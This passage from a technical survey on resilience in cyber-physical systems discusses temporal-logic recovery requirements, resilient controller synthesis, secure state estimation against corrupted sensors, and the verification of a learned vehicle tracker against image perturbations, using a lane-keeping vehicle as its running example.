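| 2.7 s | 1.35 m | From 2.1 s until 3.4 s | (0.7, 10) | Met, with 0.65 m to spare |
| 4.1 s | 2.05 m | From 2.1 s until 6.2 s | (−2.1, 10) | Broken |

If the handover is complete at 1.0 s, the vehicle was robust to the freeze, but its resilience remains untested because it had nothing to recover from.

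If the handover takes until 2.7 s, the offset is exactly 1 m at 2.0 s, which the requirement still allows, and 1.05 m at the next check at 2.1 s, which is the first violation. The vehicle turns back at 1.35 m and takes 0.7 s to cover the 0.35 m to the band, so it complies again at 3.4 s. Recovery takes 1.3 s, which is 0.7 s less than allowed, and the vehicle then complies for 20 s, which is 10 s more than required.

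If the handover takes until 4.1 s, the vehicle returns 2.1 s too late and exceeds the hard limit by 5 cm. Both bounds therefore restrict how late the vehicle may detect the frozen image.

### Adding a limit on depth

The late handover breaks the hard limit, but the pair doesn't show this because its −2.1 depends only on how long the vehicle was outside the 1 m band. If the designers had allowed 5 s for recovery instead of 2 s, the same run would have scored (0.9, 10), a success on both counts, even though the vehicle was 2.05 m from the lane centre at its worst. Under the 2 s allowance, a vehicle that a gust threw 5 m sideways into oncoming traffic would score (0.7, 10) if it also came back after 1.3 s.

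Designers therefore have to state the hard limit G(|e| ≤ 2) as a separate requirement, and they may also want intermediate guarantees for the time before full recovery. It is best to score the hard limit separately, in metres. The logic of Chen and colleagues can express the limit, since any formula φ is equivalent to a recovery formula with a deadline of zero and a duration of one time step. But with a deadline of zero, the first number of the pair can never be positive. The hard limit's pair therefore ranks below (0.7, 10) even when the vehicle meets the limit, so combining the two requirements with "and" would keep only the hard limit's pair and lose the information about recovery. With separate scores, the run with handover at 2.7 s has 0.65 m to spare on the hard limit, and 0.7 s and 10 s to spare on recovery.

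### Recovering from every violation

A vehicle may leave its lane many times on a long drive, and it should recover each time. Read literally, the obvious formula for this, "always R(φ)", is much stricter, although Chen and colleagues describe it as applying the recovery requirement to each recovery in the interval.

The problem arises at times when φ still holds. The recovery formula requires φ to be false until the switch, so if φ is true now, the switch must happen now and φ must hold for the next β. In the run with handover at 2.7 s, the vehicle is compliant at 2.0 s but violates φ at the next check, 0.1 s later. R(φ) is therefore false at 2.0 s, and so is "always R(φ)", although the vehicle later recovers as required. The same happens at the last compliant step before any new violation, as long as β is longer than one step. In effect, "always R(φ)" lets a system start in violation and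 recover once, but never violate φ again.

An example in the paper shows the effect. The requirement is that a signal stay above zero, α is one step and β is two, and Chen and colleagues score "always R(φ)" over 20 steps. The worst pairs are (−1, 2), (1, −1) and (−2, 3), from steps 0, 5 and 13. At steps 0 and 13, the signal took two and three steps to recover instead of one. At step 5, the signal was already above zero but stayed there for only one step instead of two. If α were three steps, the recoveries from steps 0 and 13 would both be on time, but the formula would still fail at step 5.

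A small change repairs the formula:

$$G\big(\neg\varphi \rightarrow R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)\big)$$

The recovery requirement now applies only while the system violates φ. In the run with handover at 2.7 s, it applies from 2.1 s until just before 3.4 s, and the vehicle meets it throughout. The same logic can express the repaired formula, because "¬φ implies R(φ)" means "φ or R(φ)", and φ is equivalent to a recovery formula.

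The repair corrects the verdict but not the scores. At 2.0 s, the rules assign the pair (0, 0) to φ and (2, −9.9) to R(φ). Neither pair dominates the other, and neither shows that the formula is true. A more useful report would give one pair for each violation, measured from its start, and the worst of these pairs.

For the lane-keeping vehicle, the whole requirement is now

$$G(|e| \le 2) \;\wedge\; G\big(|e| > 1 \rightarrow R_{2,10}(|e| \le 1)\big)$$

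This requirement still allows a vehicle to spend 2 s of every 12 s outside the 1 m band, or a sixth of its journey, because a new violation may begin as soon as the 10 s end. If that is too much, the designers can lengthen β or limit the total loss over the journey.

### A drone and a flock

Chen and colleagues tested their scores on a simulated drone that delivers packages to the roofs of two neighbouring buildings. Its controller was a conventional PID controller, which computes each command from the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change, so the test involved no learned component. The load disturbed the drone, which climbed in an unsteady spiral and repeatedly came too close to a building. The flight lasted 130 s, and α and β were both 4 s. The table shows the scores for each requirement as a whole, evaluated at the start of the flight.

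| Requirement | Pair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 120 m throughout | (4, 126) | The drone never violated it |
| Begin a 1 s hover at the first delivery point within 43 s | (0.1, 45.5) | The hover began 3.9 s late |
| Begin a 3 s hover at the second delivery point within 65 s | (−0.2, 65.05) | The hover began 4.2 s late |
| Stay at least 1.5 m from the buildings throughout | (−73.3, 48.7) | The last violation ended 77.3 s into the flight |

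"Within 43 s" is measured from the moment the requirement is evaluated, so a requirement that is false at the start becomes true once the hover is less than 43 s away. For each of the two deliveries, the recovery time equals the delivery's delay.

The score of −73.3 exaggerates how badly the drone kept its distance, mostly because of how the formula is written. The requirement is "never too close from now on", which can't become true until the last violation is over, however quickly the drone corrects each one. Chen and colleagues also moved "always" outside the recovery formula, so that the recovery formula applies to the distance at each moment. The worst recovery then began 8.4 s into the flight. The drone took 4.25 s to regain its distance, which was 0.25 s too long, and kept it for 9.8 s, which was 5.8 s longer than required. The resulting pair, (−0.25, 5.8), describes the flight far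 better than the original score.

The same change gives "always R(φ)" a score of (4, −4) for height, even though the drone stayed below 120 m for the whole flight. This pair comes from the last moment of the recording, when no time is left to show that the drone stays compliant. Engineers using these scores should therefore stop evaluating at least β before the recording ends.

For the first delivery, the separate scores show a brief early arrival that the single pair does not. The drone came within 1 m of the delivery point 42.9 s into the flight, just before the deadline, but drifted away after half a second. The hover that counted began four seconds later.

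A second simulation used a flock of 30 artificial birds that follow simple rules for staying together. During three 50 s periods, Chen and colleagues displaced 20 of the birds at random by up to 20 m. With α and β at 30 s, one of the pairs that determine the score for keeping the flock in one group is (−42.7, 17.2). This pair comes from a moment in the first disturbance when the flock had broken up and took another 72.7 s to reunite. The flock then stayed together for 47.2 s, until the next disturbance began. Chen and colleagues conclude that the flocking rules are resilient to repeated disturbances, although in this case the flock reunited much later than their deadline.

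### Planning for recovery

Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the two scores to choose a controller's commands. Fast recovery and lasting recovery often conflict, because a vehicle that swerves back into its lane may overshoot and leave on the other side. Their controller, ResilienC, needs a linear model of the system and works as follows:

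1. From the present state, predict the states that a sequence of commands would produce over a fixed number of steps. A variable for each step is 1 if φ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and counters derive the recovery time and the durability from these variables.
2. Find the plan with the greatest durability among those that recover by a generous deadline.
3. Tighten the deadline to one step less than that plan needed, and search again. Repeat until no plan can meet the deadline.
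4. Discard every plan whose pair ranks below another's.
5. Choose one of the remaining plans according to a preference set in advance, carry out only its first command, and start again from the new state.

Each search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear equations and some whole-number variables. The method finds every optimal pair within the planning horizon, but the time each search takes can grow exponentially with the number of steps and the length of the formula.

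In a simulated lane-keeping test, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s started outside its lane and had to return within 1.8 s and then stay in it for 2.5 s. ResilienC found three optimal pairs.

| Plan | Requirement met after | It then holds for | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| Intermediate | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| Aggressive | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

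The three plans tie in the ranking because each meets one bound and misses the other. But the cautious plan returns to the lane only 0.4 s later than the aggressive one and then stays there at least twenty times as long. It stays for 4.0 s, until the planning horizon ends, so the true duration may be longer.

The preference in step 5 therefore determines the final choice. Over a full run of 60 steps, a preference for fast recovery led to (0.3, −2.1) and a preference for durability led to (−0.2, 1.5). A rule that favours whichever goal is currently harder to reach led to (0, −1.9), meaning that the vehicle returned exactly on time but left again after 0.6 s. A rule that picks the plan closest to the ideal pair gave the same result as the preference for durability.

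The conflict can also arise without overshooting. In another test, two robots had to deliver packages by set deadlines and keep their batteries above a minimum level. In one plan, the robot with the slower charger recharged before delivering, so the requirement was met only after 29 steps but then held for 24. In another plan, that robot skipped charging, and the requirement was met after 16 steps but failed 15 steps later, when the battery ran low.

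Speed is a problem for practical use. In the lane-keeping test, the vehicle needed a new command every 100 ms, and choosing one took 78 ms on average, which leaves little room for slower cases. The two robots also used 100 ms time steps, but each choice took 11.5 s. Chen and colleagues suggest training a much faster neural network to imitate the planner's decisions, but they leave this for future work. Such a network would be a learned controller, and the planner's optimality would not automatically carry over to it.

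ResilienC also needs to know the present state. With a frozen camera's estimate, it would find no violation to repair.

### A tracker with learned perception

*Formal verification of robustness and resilience of learning-enabled state estimation systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2020) studies a system that uses neural networks to estimate the state. The system tracks a single vehicle through aerial video that covers about 35 square kilometres, in which each vehicle is less than 10 pixels wide. One network decides whether a moving patch is a vehicle, and another locates vehicles in patches that may contain several. The system doesn't control anything, so it corresponds to the part of a closed loop that produces the state estimate x̂.

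A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements, connects the detections into a track. For each frame, it predicts the vehicle's position and accepts the nearest detection within a search range. If there is none, it uses the prediction and widens the search range.

Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who alters the images slightly so that the networks miss some vehicles. If they miss the right one, the filter may accept a neighbouring vehicle instead and continue with the wrong track. Let $d_k$ be the distance at step *k* between the attacked track and the original one, *e* the last step, and *l* to *u* the steps around the attack. The two properties are then two minimisation problems over all attacked tracks:

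$$\text{robustness} = \min\ (\text{total change to the images}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=0}^{e} d_k > \varepsilon_1$$

$$\text{resilience} = \min\ \Big(\max_{l \le k \le u} d_k\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_e > \varepsilon_2$$

Robustness is the least effort an attacker needs to push the accumulated error above a threshold, much like the largest tolerated disturbance. Resilience is the smallest peak error from which the tracker fails to return by the end. Higher values are better for both.

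This second measure includes the depth of the violation, which the pair of scores for the recovery formula leaves out, but it hardly accounts for the timing that those scores measure. A track that returns after two steps and one that returns just before the end both count as recovered, and the recovery does not have to last. The measure also compares the track with the one the system would have produced without an attack, not with the vehicle's true path. If the system was following the wrong vehicle before the attack, returning to that vehicle therefore counts as a recovery.

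The verification method relies on the filter accepting only one detection per frame. Only a few detections lie within the search range, so an attacker can cause only a few different errors at each step. To make the filter accept a more distant detection, the attacker has to hide all the nearer ones, and hiding each one takes some effort. The possible tracks therefore form a finite tree, and the effort required for each branch is known. A program builds the whole tree for the attacked frames, continues each track to the end, and finds the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that the robustness problem is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow on long attacks. Their tests used tracks of up to 20 steps and attacks on a few consecutive frames.

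In one test, the attack effort almost doubled, from 10.47 to 20.58, but the tracker's error hardly increased because the search range excluded more distant detections. In another, an attack on a single frame made the tracker jump to a vehicle in the opposite lane, but it returned to the original vehicle four frames later. The filter had kept its estimate of the direction of travel, so its next predictions followed the original lane, away from the wrong vehicle.

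Two further tracks show that a track can be robust without being resilient, and vice versa. The robust track stayed below an error threshold at every step, but its error kept growing until the end. The resilient track exceeded the threshold at step 9 and then returned to the original track.

Huang and colleagues computed both values for a scene with attacks on steps 6 to 8. With ε₁ set to 120 and ε₂ set to 1, they obtained a robustness of 6.81 and a resilience of 53.65. The tracker therefore recovered from every attack in this scene whose peak error was below 53.65. They chose the thresholds from experience, and other thresholds would give different values.

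Huang and colleagues then redesigned the tracker to raise an alarm when the filter's uncertainty grows and to track the vehicles near the target as well. Detections of those vehicles are then already assigned, so the filter is less likely to mistake one of them for the target. They report that the redesigned tracker is more robust and no less precise.

The two values are less certain than the term "verification" implies. The search through the tree is complete, but the size of the image change assigned to each branch comes from attack algorithms that look for a small change without proving it is the smallest. A better attack might need less than 6.81. The tree also covers only errors in which the filter accepts the wrong detection or none. It has no branch for a misaligned camera that shifts every reported position by the same amount, and the tracker could follow the shifted track to the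 end without any sign of a fault.

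## Requirements for failures nobody foresaw

Huang and colleagues verified their vehicle tracker against image attacks, but their analysis has no branch for a misaligned camera. They could add one, and a critic could then name another failure that they had left out. This suggests an objection to any formal requirement on resilience:

1. A formal requirement applies to a defined set of situations.
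2. A failure that nobody foresaw is in no set that anyone defined.
3. So no formal requirement applies to a failure that nobody foresaw.

In the research roadmap *Resilient Cyberphysical Systems and their Application Drivers*, Chaterji, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) write that verification frameworks need engineers to specify faults in advance, which is often impossible because the system is too large or because nobody can anticipate every bad configuration. They distinguish resilience by design, which includes verified software and "remains blind to future events", from resilience by reaction, in which a system detects errors and reconfigures itself while running. They also warn that defences against problems that never arise can make a system more fragile when something else goes wrong, much as a model can overfit its training data.

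A second objection is that the concept of resilience is redundant. The claim "the vehicle recovers from every failure in *D*" assumes that the failure is in *D*, so it looks like an ordinary guarantee with a weaker assumption.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is false as stated. Anyone can define a set that contains every failure, including unforeseen ones, by allowing every sensor to report anything and every actuator to do anything at any time. But engineers can't guarantee anything useful about a vehicle whose wheels may turn at random. The question is whether they can describe a set that is small enough to allow a guarantee and still contains failures whose causes they never thought of.

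### Describing failures by their effect

Suppose three sensors measure the vehicle's offset from the lane centre. The engineers assume that at most one sensor may be wrong by any amount, while the others are accurate to 0.1 m. Two correct sensors report 0.2 m and 0.3 m, and the third reports 50 m. The average is 16.8 m, which is useless, but the median is 0.3 m.

The median is within 0.1 m of the true value whatever the third sensor reports. If the faulty reading is higher or lower than both correct ones, the median is a correct reading. If it falls between them, the median is the faulty reading, which is still within 0.1 m because both correct readings are. By the same reasoning, the median of 2*q* + 1 sensors tolerates *q* faulty ones.

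The assumption applies regardless of why the sensor is wrong. It covers a frozen image, a loose cable and an attack that nobody has invented yet. It also covers a spider web across the lens, even if no engineer considered that possibility.

Bulusu's taxonomy classifies each disturbance by its origin, the layer where it appears and its effect, which can be a corrupted value, disturbed timing or a mismatch between the model and the physical process. A fake GPS signal and a slowly drifting sensor have different origins, but both corrupt values at the sensor layer, so the same vote can handle both.

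A list of effects can also be incomplete. In one of Bulusu's examples, a new payload changes a drone's inertia, the firmware keeps its old control settings, and the drone becomes unstable. All its sensors could be correct, so voting among them would not help. The engineers would need a separate allowance, such as "the mass may differ from the model by up to 20%".

Still, a failure's effects are easier to list than its causes. A sensor normally influences the rest of the vehicle only through its messages, so "any message at any time, or none" covers everything it can do through them. The list is incomplete if the sensor can affect the vehicle in another way, for instance by short-circuiting the power supply it shares with the other two sensors.

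The vote also depends on the number of faulty sensors. If two sensors fail together and both report 50 m, the median is 50 m. A less obvious and more dangerous failure occurs when the vehicle is 0.9 m from the centre but two cameras have frozen on images that show it at the centre. The readings are then 0, 0 and 0.9 m, so the vote returns 0 and discards the only correct reading.

### How many corrupted sensors an estimate can survive

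Sensors often measure different quantities, so a simple vote isn't possible. A vehicle may have to estimate its offset and sideways speed from a camera, a satellite receiver and an inertial sensor. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi established how many corrupted sensors such an estimate can tolerate when the system is linear. In the simplest version, the state follows known equations, uncorrupted sensors measure without error, and at most *q* sensors are corrupted. The corrupted sensors may report anything, but they stay the same while the estimator collects data.

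The estimator can always recover the state if and only if the sensor readings from that period are still enough to determine it after removing any 2*q* sensors.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose two states, *x* and *x′*, give different readings on only 2*q* sensors. If *q* of these sensors report what they would in state *x* and the other *q* report what they would in state *x′*, no estimator can tell whether the state is *x* and the second group is corrupted, or the state is *x′* and the first group is corrupted.

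The condition is also sufficient. The true state agrees with all but at most *q* sensors. If a second state did too, the two states would differ on at most 2*q* sensors, which the condition rules out. The estimator can therefore look for the one state that agrees with all but at most *q* sensors. This argument doesn't depend on linearity, but linearity lets engineers check the condition with matrix algebra.

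A system can therefore tolerate corruption in fewer than half of its sensors, and sometimes in far fewer. Suppose two of the vehicle's sensors measure its offset and a third measures its sideways speed. The offset sensors report 0 m and 0.9 m, and the speed sensor reports 0. Either offset could be correct, because a vehicle that stays at either one has a sideways speed of 0. So this vehicle can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor, and adding speed sensors would not help. If the third sensor measured the offset instead, the vehicle could tolerate one corrupted sensor, since it can calculate its sideways speed from successive offsets.

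Real sensors are noisy, so the estimator can only keep the error within a bound. It also has to find the corrupted sensors. Trying every group of 10 among 40 sensors would take about 848 million attempts. *On the computational complexity of the secure state-reconstruction problem* (2022) identifies a class of linear systems for which the problem can be solved in polynomial time. In these systems, each eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the motion has only one independent eigenvector. The vehicle in the example belongs to this class if its sideways speed is constant.

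### Counting disturbances

Besides sensor faults, a slipping wheel or a jammed actuator can keep a command from having its intended result. *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) proposed a way to count such events without modelling how often or why they occur. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended this method from safety to a much wider range of requirements.

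Both build on reactive synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from a requirement. The program models the problem as a game on a finite graph of states. The controller chooses the next state from some states, and the environment chooses it from the others. The controller wins if the run satisfies the requirement, whatever the environment does.

Disturbances are hard to model in this game. If the environment can cause them at any time, it can usually defeat every controller. A realistic model of their frequency is difficult to build and makes the game much larger. The proposal was to add a second kind of connection to the graph, called a disturbance edge. Whenever the controller moves, a disturbance may override the move and send the system along one of these edges instead. The game assigns no probability to disturbances and only counts how often they occur.

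The value of a state *v*, which Neider and colleagues call its resilience, is

$$r(v) = \sup\{\alpha : \text{some strategy from } v \text{ wins every run with fewer than } \alpha \text{ disturbances}\}$$

A state with value 0 is lost even without disturbances. With value 1, the controller wins without disturbances, but a single one may defeat it. With value 3, it wins despite any two disturbances, but three may defeat it. A value of ω means that the controller wins despite any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many, and ω + 1 means that it wins despite infinitely many.

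Neider and colleagues illustrate these values with a girl, Alice, whose father repeatedly asks her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so the value is ω + 1. If she sends her brother Bob, their father may get angry, which is acceptable occasionally but not forever, so the value is ω. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may drop the jug, so the value is 1.

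A small game about the lane-keeping vehicle shows how to calculate the values. When the vehicle is in the middle of the lane, the controller can keep it there, overtake a lorry or park in a lay-by for good. If it overtakes, the lorry's driver determines whether the vehicle returns to the middle or ends up at the edge of the lane. From the edge, the controller steers back to the middle. A disturbance in the middle moves the vehicle to the edge, and one at the edge moves it into the ditch, where it stays.

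| State | Next state without a disturbance | Next state after a disturbance | Value for "never in the ditch" | Value if the vehicle must also keep overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle, overtaking or lay-by | Edge | 2 | 1 |
| Overtaking | Middle or edge, as the other driver chooses | None possible | 1 | 1 |
| Edge | Middle | Ditch | 1 | 1 |
| Lay-by | Lay-by | None possible | ω + 1 | 0 |
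| Ditch | Ditch | None possible | 0 | 0 |

The calculation starts from the lost states and alternates between two rules. If a disturbance edge leads from one state to another whose value *k* is known, the disturbance rule gives the first state a value of at most *k* + 1. The risk rule gives a state the smallest value *k* for which the environment can force the controller either to violate the requirement or to visit a state with value *k* or less.

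For "never in the ditch", only the ditch has value 0. The disturbance rule gives the edge value 1. The risk rule then gives overtaking value 1, because the other driver can force the vehicle to the edge. The risk rule doesn't apply to the middle, because the controller can stay there. The disturbance rule gives the middle value 2, one more than the edge. Neither rule can assign a value to the lay-by, so its value is either ω or ω + 1. To determine which, Neider and colleagues solve a modified game in which the environment controls the disturbances. A vehicle parked in the lay-by wins that game too, so the lay-by has value ω + 1.

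Ordinary synthesis could produce a controller that overtakes constantly, because overtaking leads to the ditch only if a disturbance occurs. An optimally resilient controller stays in the middle or parks, because either choice can survive one disturbance on the way. If the vehicle must also overtake repeatedly, it has to take the risk, and the value of the middle falls to 1. The value of the lay-by falls from the highest to the lowest because a parked vehicle never overtakes.

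This method adds only a polynomial amount of work to solving the game without disturbances. It requires that programs can solve the underlying games and that one side or the other can always force a win. The basic algorithm also requires that the beginning of a run never affects who wins, although Neider and colleagues show how to convert many other games into this form. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) covers games with infinitely many states.

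Neider and colleagues chose the word "resilience" to avoid the ambiguity of "robustness" and "fault tolerance", whereas the 2016 paper calls its controllers "robust". Like the disturbance radius, the resilience value is a measure of robustness, but it is based on the number of disturbances instead of their size. It does not reflect their timing. Two disturbances in a row put the vehicle in the ditch, but it survives a thousand if it returns to the middle after each one.

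The controller also has to know the current state. Neider and colleagues point out that a strategy needs no warning of a disturbance, since the controller can compare the state it reaches with the intended one. A controller that relies on a frozen camera can't make this comparison.

### Where the disturbance edges come from

The method doesn't require a cause for each disturbance, but someone still has to specify the disturbance edges. Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020) note in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* that earlier work assumes these edges are given, and that a good disturbance model is not always easy to obtain. They generate the edges automatically for systems with continuous states.

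Their example is a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes drives through spilled water, which makes its movements imprecise. If the designers assume that water may be everywhere all the time, no controller can guarantee that the coffee arrives. If they ignore water, the robot may hit a door frame. Samuel and colleagues therefore use two sets of disturbances, a normal one and a larger one that includes rare spikes. A program divides the robot's states into a grid and works out which cells the robot can reach under each set. It records moves to cells that the robot can reach only under the larger set as disturbance edges. The resulting controller meets the requirement under normal disturbances and tolerates as many spikes as the grid model allows, for example by keeping the robot away from door frames.

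Counting the large disturbances a system can tolerate adds information that its disturbance radius doesn't provide. A vehicle that halves its offset at every step and must stay within 1 m of the centre has a disturbance radius of 0.5 m. Suppose normal disturbances are at most 0.1 m, which keeps the offset within 0.2 m, and occasional spikes reach 0.6 m. One spike can take the vehicle to 0.7 m, a second immediately afterwards to 0.95 m, and a third to 1.075 m. The vehicle therefore tolerates any two spikes, although each exceeds its disturbance radius.

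The larger set is still an assumption. A spike of 1.5 m would take the vehicle out of its lane at once. The designers need to know how large the spikes can be, though not whether they come from water, oil or a child pushing the robot. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead assign probabilities to disturbances, but they object that these are often hard to obtain and that a high probability of success doesn't show whether the controller would be certain to succeed without spikes. *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies* describes a related method for robots, which also checks that a strategy still meets its specification after a certain number of unexpected jumps between states.

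### A limited number of changes and a deadline

Counting alone doesn't set a deadline. Alturki, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Formalization and Computational Complexity of Resilience Problems for Cyber-Physical Systems*, defined resilience for systems that must reach a goal despite changes in their surroundings, and Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, added time limits. The 2024 definition has three numbers:

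- *n*, the number of changes that the environment may make;
- *a*, the number of time steps during which it may make them;
- *b*, the additional time allowed for recovery.

With *n* = 0, the system needs a plan that reaches its goal within *a* + *b* steps and avoids every critical situation, such as a collision. With *n* = 1, the plan must also be one that the system can replace, after any permitted change at any point in the first *a* steps, with a new plan that still reaches the goal by the original deadline. With *n* = 2, each new plan must in turn allow for one more change, and so on. Ban Kirigin and colleagues regard this replanning as the difference between resilience and robustness. Unlike the recovery formula of Chen and colleagues, the definition doesn't require the system to stay in the goal state after reaching it.

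The environment may change the system's circumstances or its goal. In the paper's main example, a researcher flies to a series of events. An airline may delay, cancel or divert the next flight, and an organiser may bring an event forward, extend it or add another. These changes are defined by their effects, so a cancelled flight is covered whether the cause is fog or a strike.

Ban Kirigin and colleagues tested the example with the verification tool Maude. With two events, a researcher who left as late as possible could not be sure of coping with even one flight change. Leaving a day earlier was enough to cope with any two changes, but not three. Checking took about 0.15 s for two changes and 7.5 s for three.

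The general problem also becomes harder with each change. For *n* = 1, a program has to determine whether a plan exists such that, for every change, another plan exists. Each further change adds another "for every" and another "exists", so *n* changes lead to 2*n* + 1 alternating choices. Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for the class Σᴾ₂ₙ₊₁ of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be increasingly hard. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. With no changes, the class is NP. The result holds for fixed *n*, *a* and *b* and has three restrictions:

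- The scenario must be progressing, which means that only a limited number of actions can happen in one time step. More precisely, every action keeps the number of recorded facts the same, uses only facts about the past or present and creates at least one fact about the future.
- It must be η-simple, which means that each description of a critical situation has fewer than η variables, for some fixed number η. A program can then check quickly whether a plan avoids these situations.
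- Individual facts must have a bounded size.

Without the second restriction, the problem is still in the next class up, Σᴾ₂ₙ₊₂. The version without time limits is undecidable in general, so no program can solve every case. Alturki and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete if facts have a bounded size and no action changes their number. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes the whole polynomial hierarchy.

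These results are consistent with the polynomial complexity of disturbance-counting games, because that complexity is measured relative to the size of a graph that lists every state, whereas a planning scenario is a short set of rules that may generate exponentially many states. All these results describe the worst case, and a particular system may be much easier to check.

### More than a weaker assumption

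The second objection is correct about the logical form of all these claims. "At most one sensor is faulty", "at most two spikes occur" and "at most *n* changes occur before step *a*" are all assumptions. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, since they explicitly model violations of the normal assumption.

However, a resilience claim usually combines several guarantees. The coffee robot has one guarantee for dry floors and another for a limited number of spikes. A vehicle can be guaranteed to stay within 1 m of the centre under normal conditions, and to stay within 2 m and return on time after a listed failure. A single guarantee covering both cases would have to rest on the weaker assumption, so it could not include the 1 m limit even under normal conditions.

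Counting disturbances also distinguishes between controllers that satisfy the same ordinary guarantee. In the game, the controller that always overtakes and the one that stays in the middle both keep the vehicle out of the ditch if no disturbance occurs, but only the second is sure to survive one disturbance. With the first, the other driver can force the vehicle to the edge of the lane, where a single disturbance moves it into the ditch.

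### Failures with a common cause

The first objection can't rule out requirements that cover unforeseen causes, but it does apply to failures that exceed the stated number or size. A single cause can produce more failures at once than the stated number. For instance, a volcanic ash cloud may cancel every flight the researcher could take. If *n* is 2, the guarantee no longer applies after the third cancellation, even though the model allows for each cancellation separately.

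Identical components make this more likely. Chaterji and colleagues describe industrial plants in which many controllers run the same software, so an attacker who finds one vulnerability can disrupt the whole system. The lane-keeping vehicle has the same weakness if its three cameras receive the same faulty update or face the same low sun.

Suppose each of three cameras fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more cameras fail on about 3 trips in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each camera's failures have a cause that affects all three. These shared failures alone defeat the vote on 50 trips in a million, about 17 times as many. With five cameras, independent failures would defeat the vote on about one trip in 100 million, but shared failures would still defeat it on 50 trips in a million.

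Engineers can instead count groups of components. Three cameras that run the same software count as a single sensor under the assumption "any one group may report anything". To tolerate the loss of one group, the vehicle needs at least two others that can each determine the offset, such as magnetic sensors in a marked lane and a laser scanner. In the game, a common cause might appear as one disturbance edge from the middle of the lane directly to the ditch, which reduces the value of the middle from 2 to 1.

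Grouping requires the engineers to know what the components share. The cameras, the magnetic sensors and the scanner use different physical principles, but they may depend on the same power supply, clock or map. The guarantee still holds if an unforeseen cause affects only one group, but it may fail if the groups are connected in a way the engineers didn't know about and so couldn't count.

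## What must still hold when performance is degraded

If a camera delivers one stale frame and then works perfectly, it has still violated the assumption "every image is fresh". A claim of the form "*A* implies *G*" then requires nothing of the controller for the rest of the run, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose the claim is "always *p* implies always *q*", where *p* means "the image is fresh" and *q* means "the vehicle is within 1 m of the lane centre". In the run below, the image is stale at step 2 and the controller responds by switching off permanently.

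| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*: fresh image | true | true | false | true | true | true |
| *q*: within 1 m | true | true | true | false | false | false |

This run satisfies the claim even though the vehicle never returns to its lane. A run in which the vehicle drifts out for two steps and then stays in its lane forever also satisfies it. A hard limit or a recovery deadline would distinguish the two runs, but only if it applied after a stale frame.

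### Five truth values instead of two

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older relative of signal temporal logic. It has the same operators without the time bounds, and it describes an endless sequence of steps at which each basic statement is either true or false. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, kept the formulas of LTL but gave them five truth values, so that a small violation of the assumption excuses only a small violation of the guarantee. "Always *p*" takes one of these values:

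| Value | How *p* behaves |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It holds at every step |
| 0111 | It fails at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | It holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | It holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | It never holds |

The four digits show whether four formulas are true, from the strictest to the weakest: "always *p*", "eventually always *p*", "always eventually *p*" and "eventually *p*". Each formula implies the next, so the possible values are 1111, 0111, 0011, 0001 and 0000. Only 1111 counts as true, and the other four are degrees of falsehood.

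The rule for implication compares the value *a* of the assumption with the value *b* of the guarantee:

$$a \rightarrow b = \begin{cases} 1111 & \text{if } a \le b \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the run above, the camera fails once, so the assumption has the value 0111. The vehicle is in its lane for only three steps, so the guarantee has the value 0001. This is lower than 0111, so the implication is no longer true and takes the value 0001. If the vehicle instead leaves its lane for two steps and then stays in it, the guarantee also has the value 0111 and the implication is true. If it weaves in and out forever, the implication has the value 0011. Tabuada and Neider point out that such intermediate values are informative because they give the weakened guarantee that remains, which in this last case is that the vehicle keeps returning to its lane.

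Engineers can apply the new semantics to any existing LTL requirement without supplying the costs or error functions that several earlier methods needed. However, verification can require more computation, because the bound on the size of the automaton it uses grows with 5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of subformulas. For ten subformulas, 5ⁿ is about 9.8 million and 2ⁿ is 1,024, although these are worst cases.

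The logic sets no deadline for recovery. A vehicle that leaves its lane for a year in response to one stale frame still satisfies the robust implication if it then returns for good, because a year contains finitely many steps. The logic also doesn't measure the size of a violation, so *q* is equally false at 1.01 m and at 50 m. Nor does it count how many assumptions fail, because "and" takes the lower of two values. Losing both the camera and the lidar for a moment is therefore treated the same as losing only the camera for a moment.

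A small fault that keeps recurring can also permit a large failure. If the camera drops one frame a day forever, the assumption has the value 0011, so the guarantee has to reach only that value too. The vehicle could then spend almost all of every day outside its lane and still meet the specification. A finite recording that contains both fresh and stale frames cannot show which of the three middle values applies, because these values depend on the rest of the infinite run.

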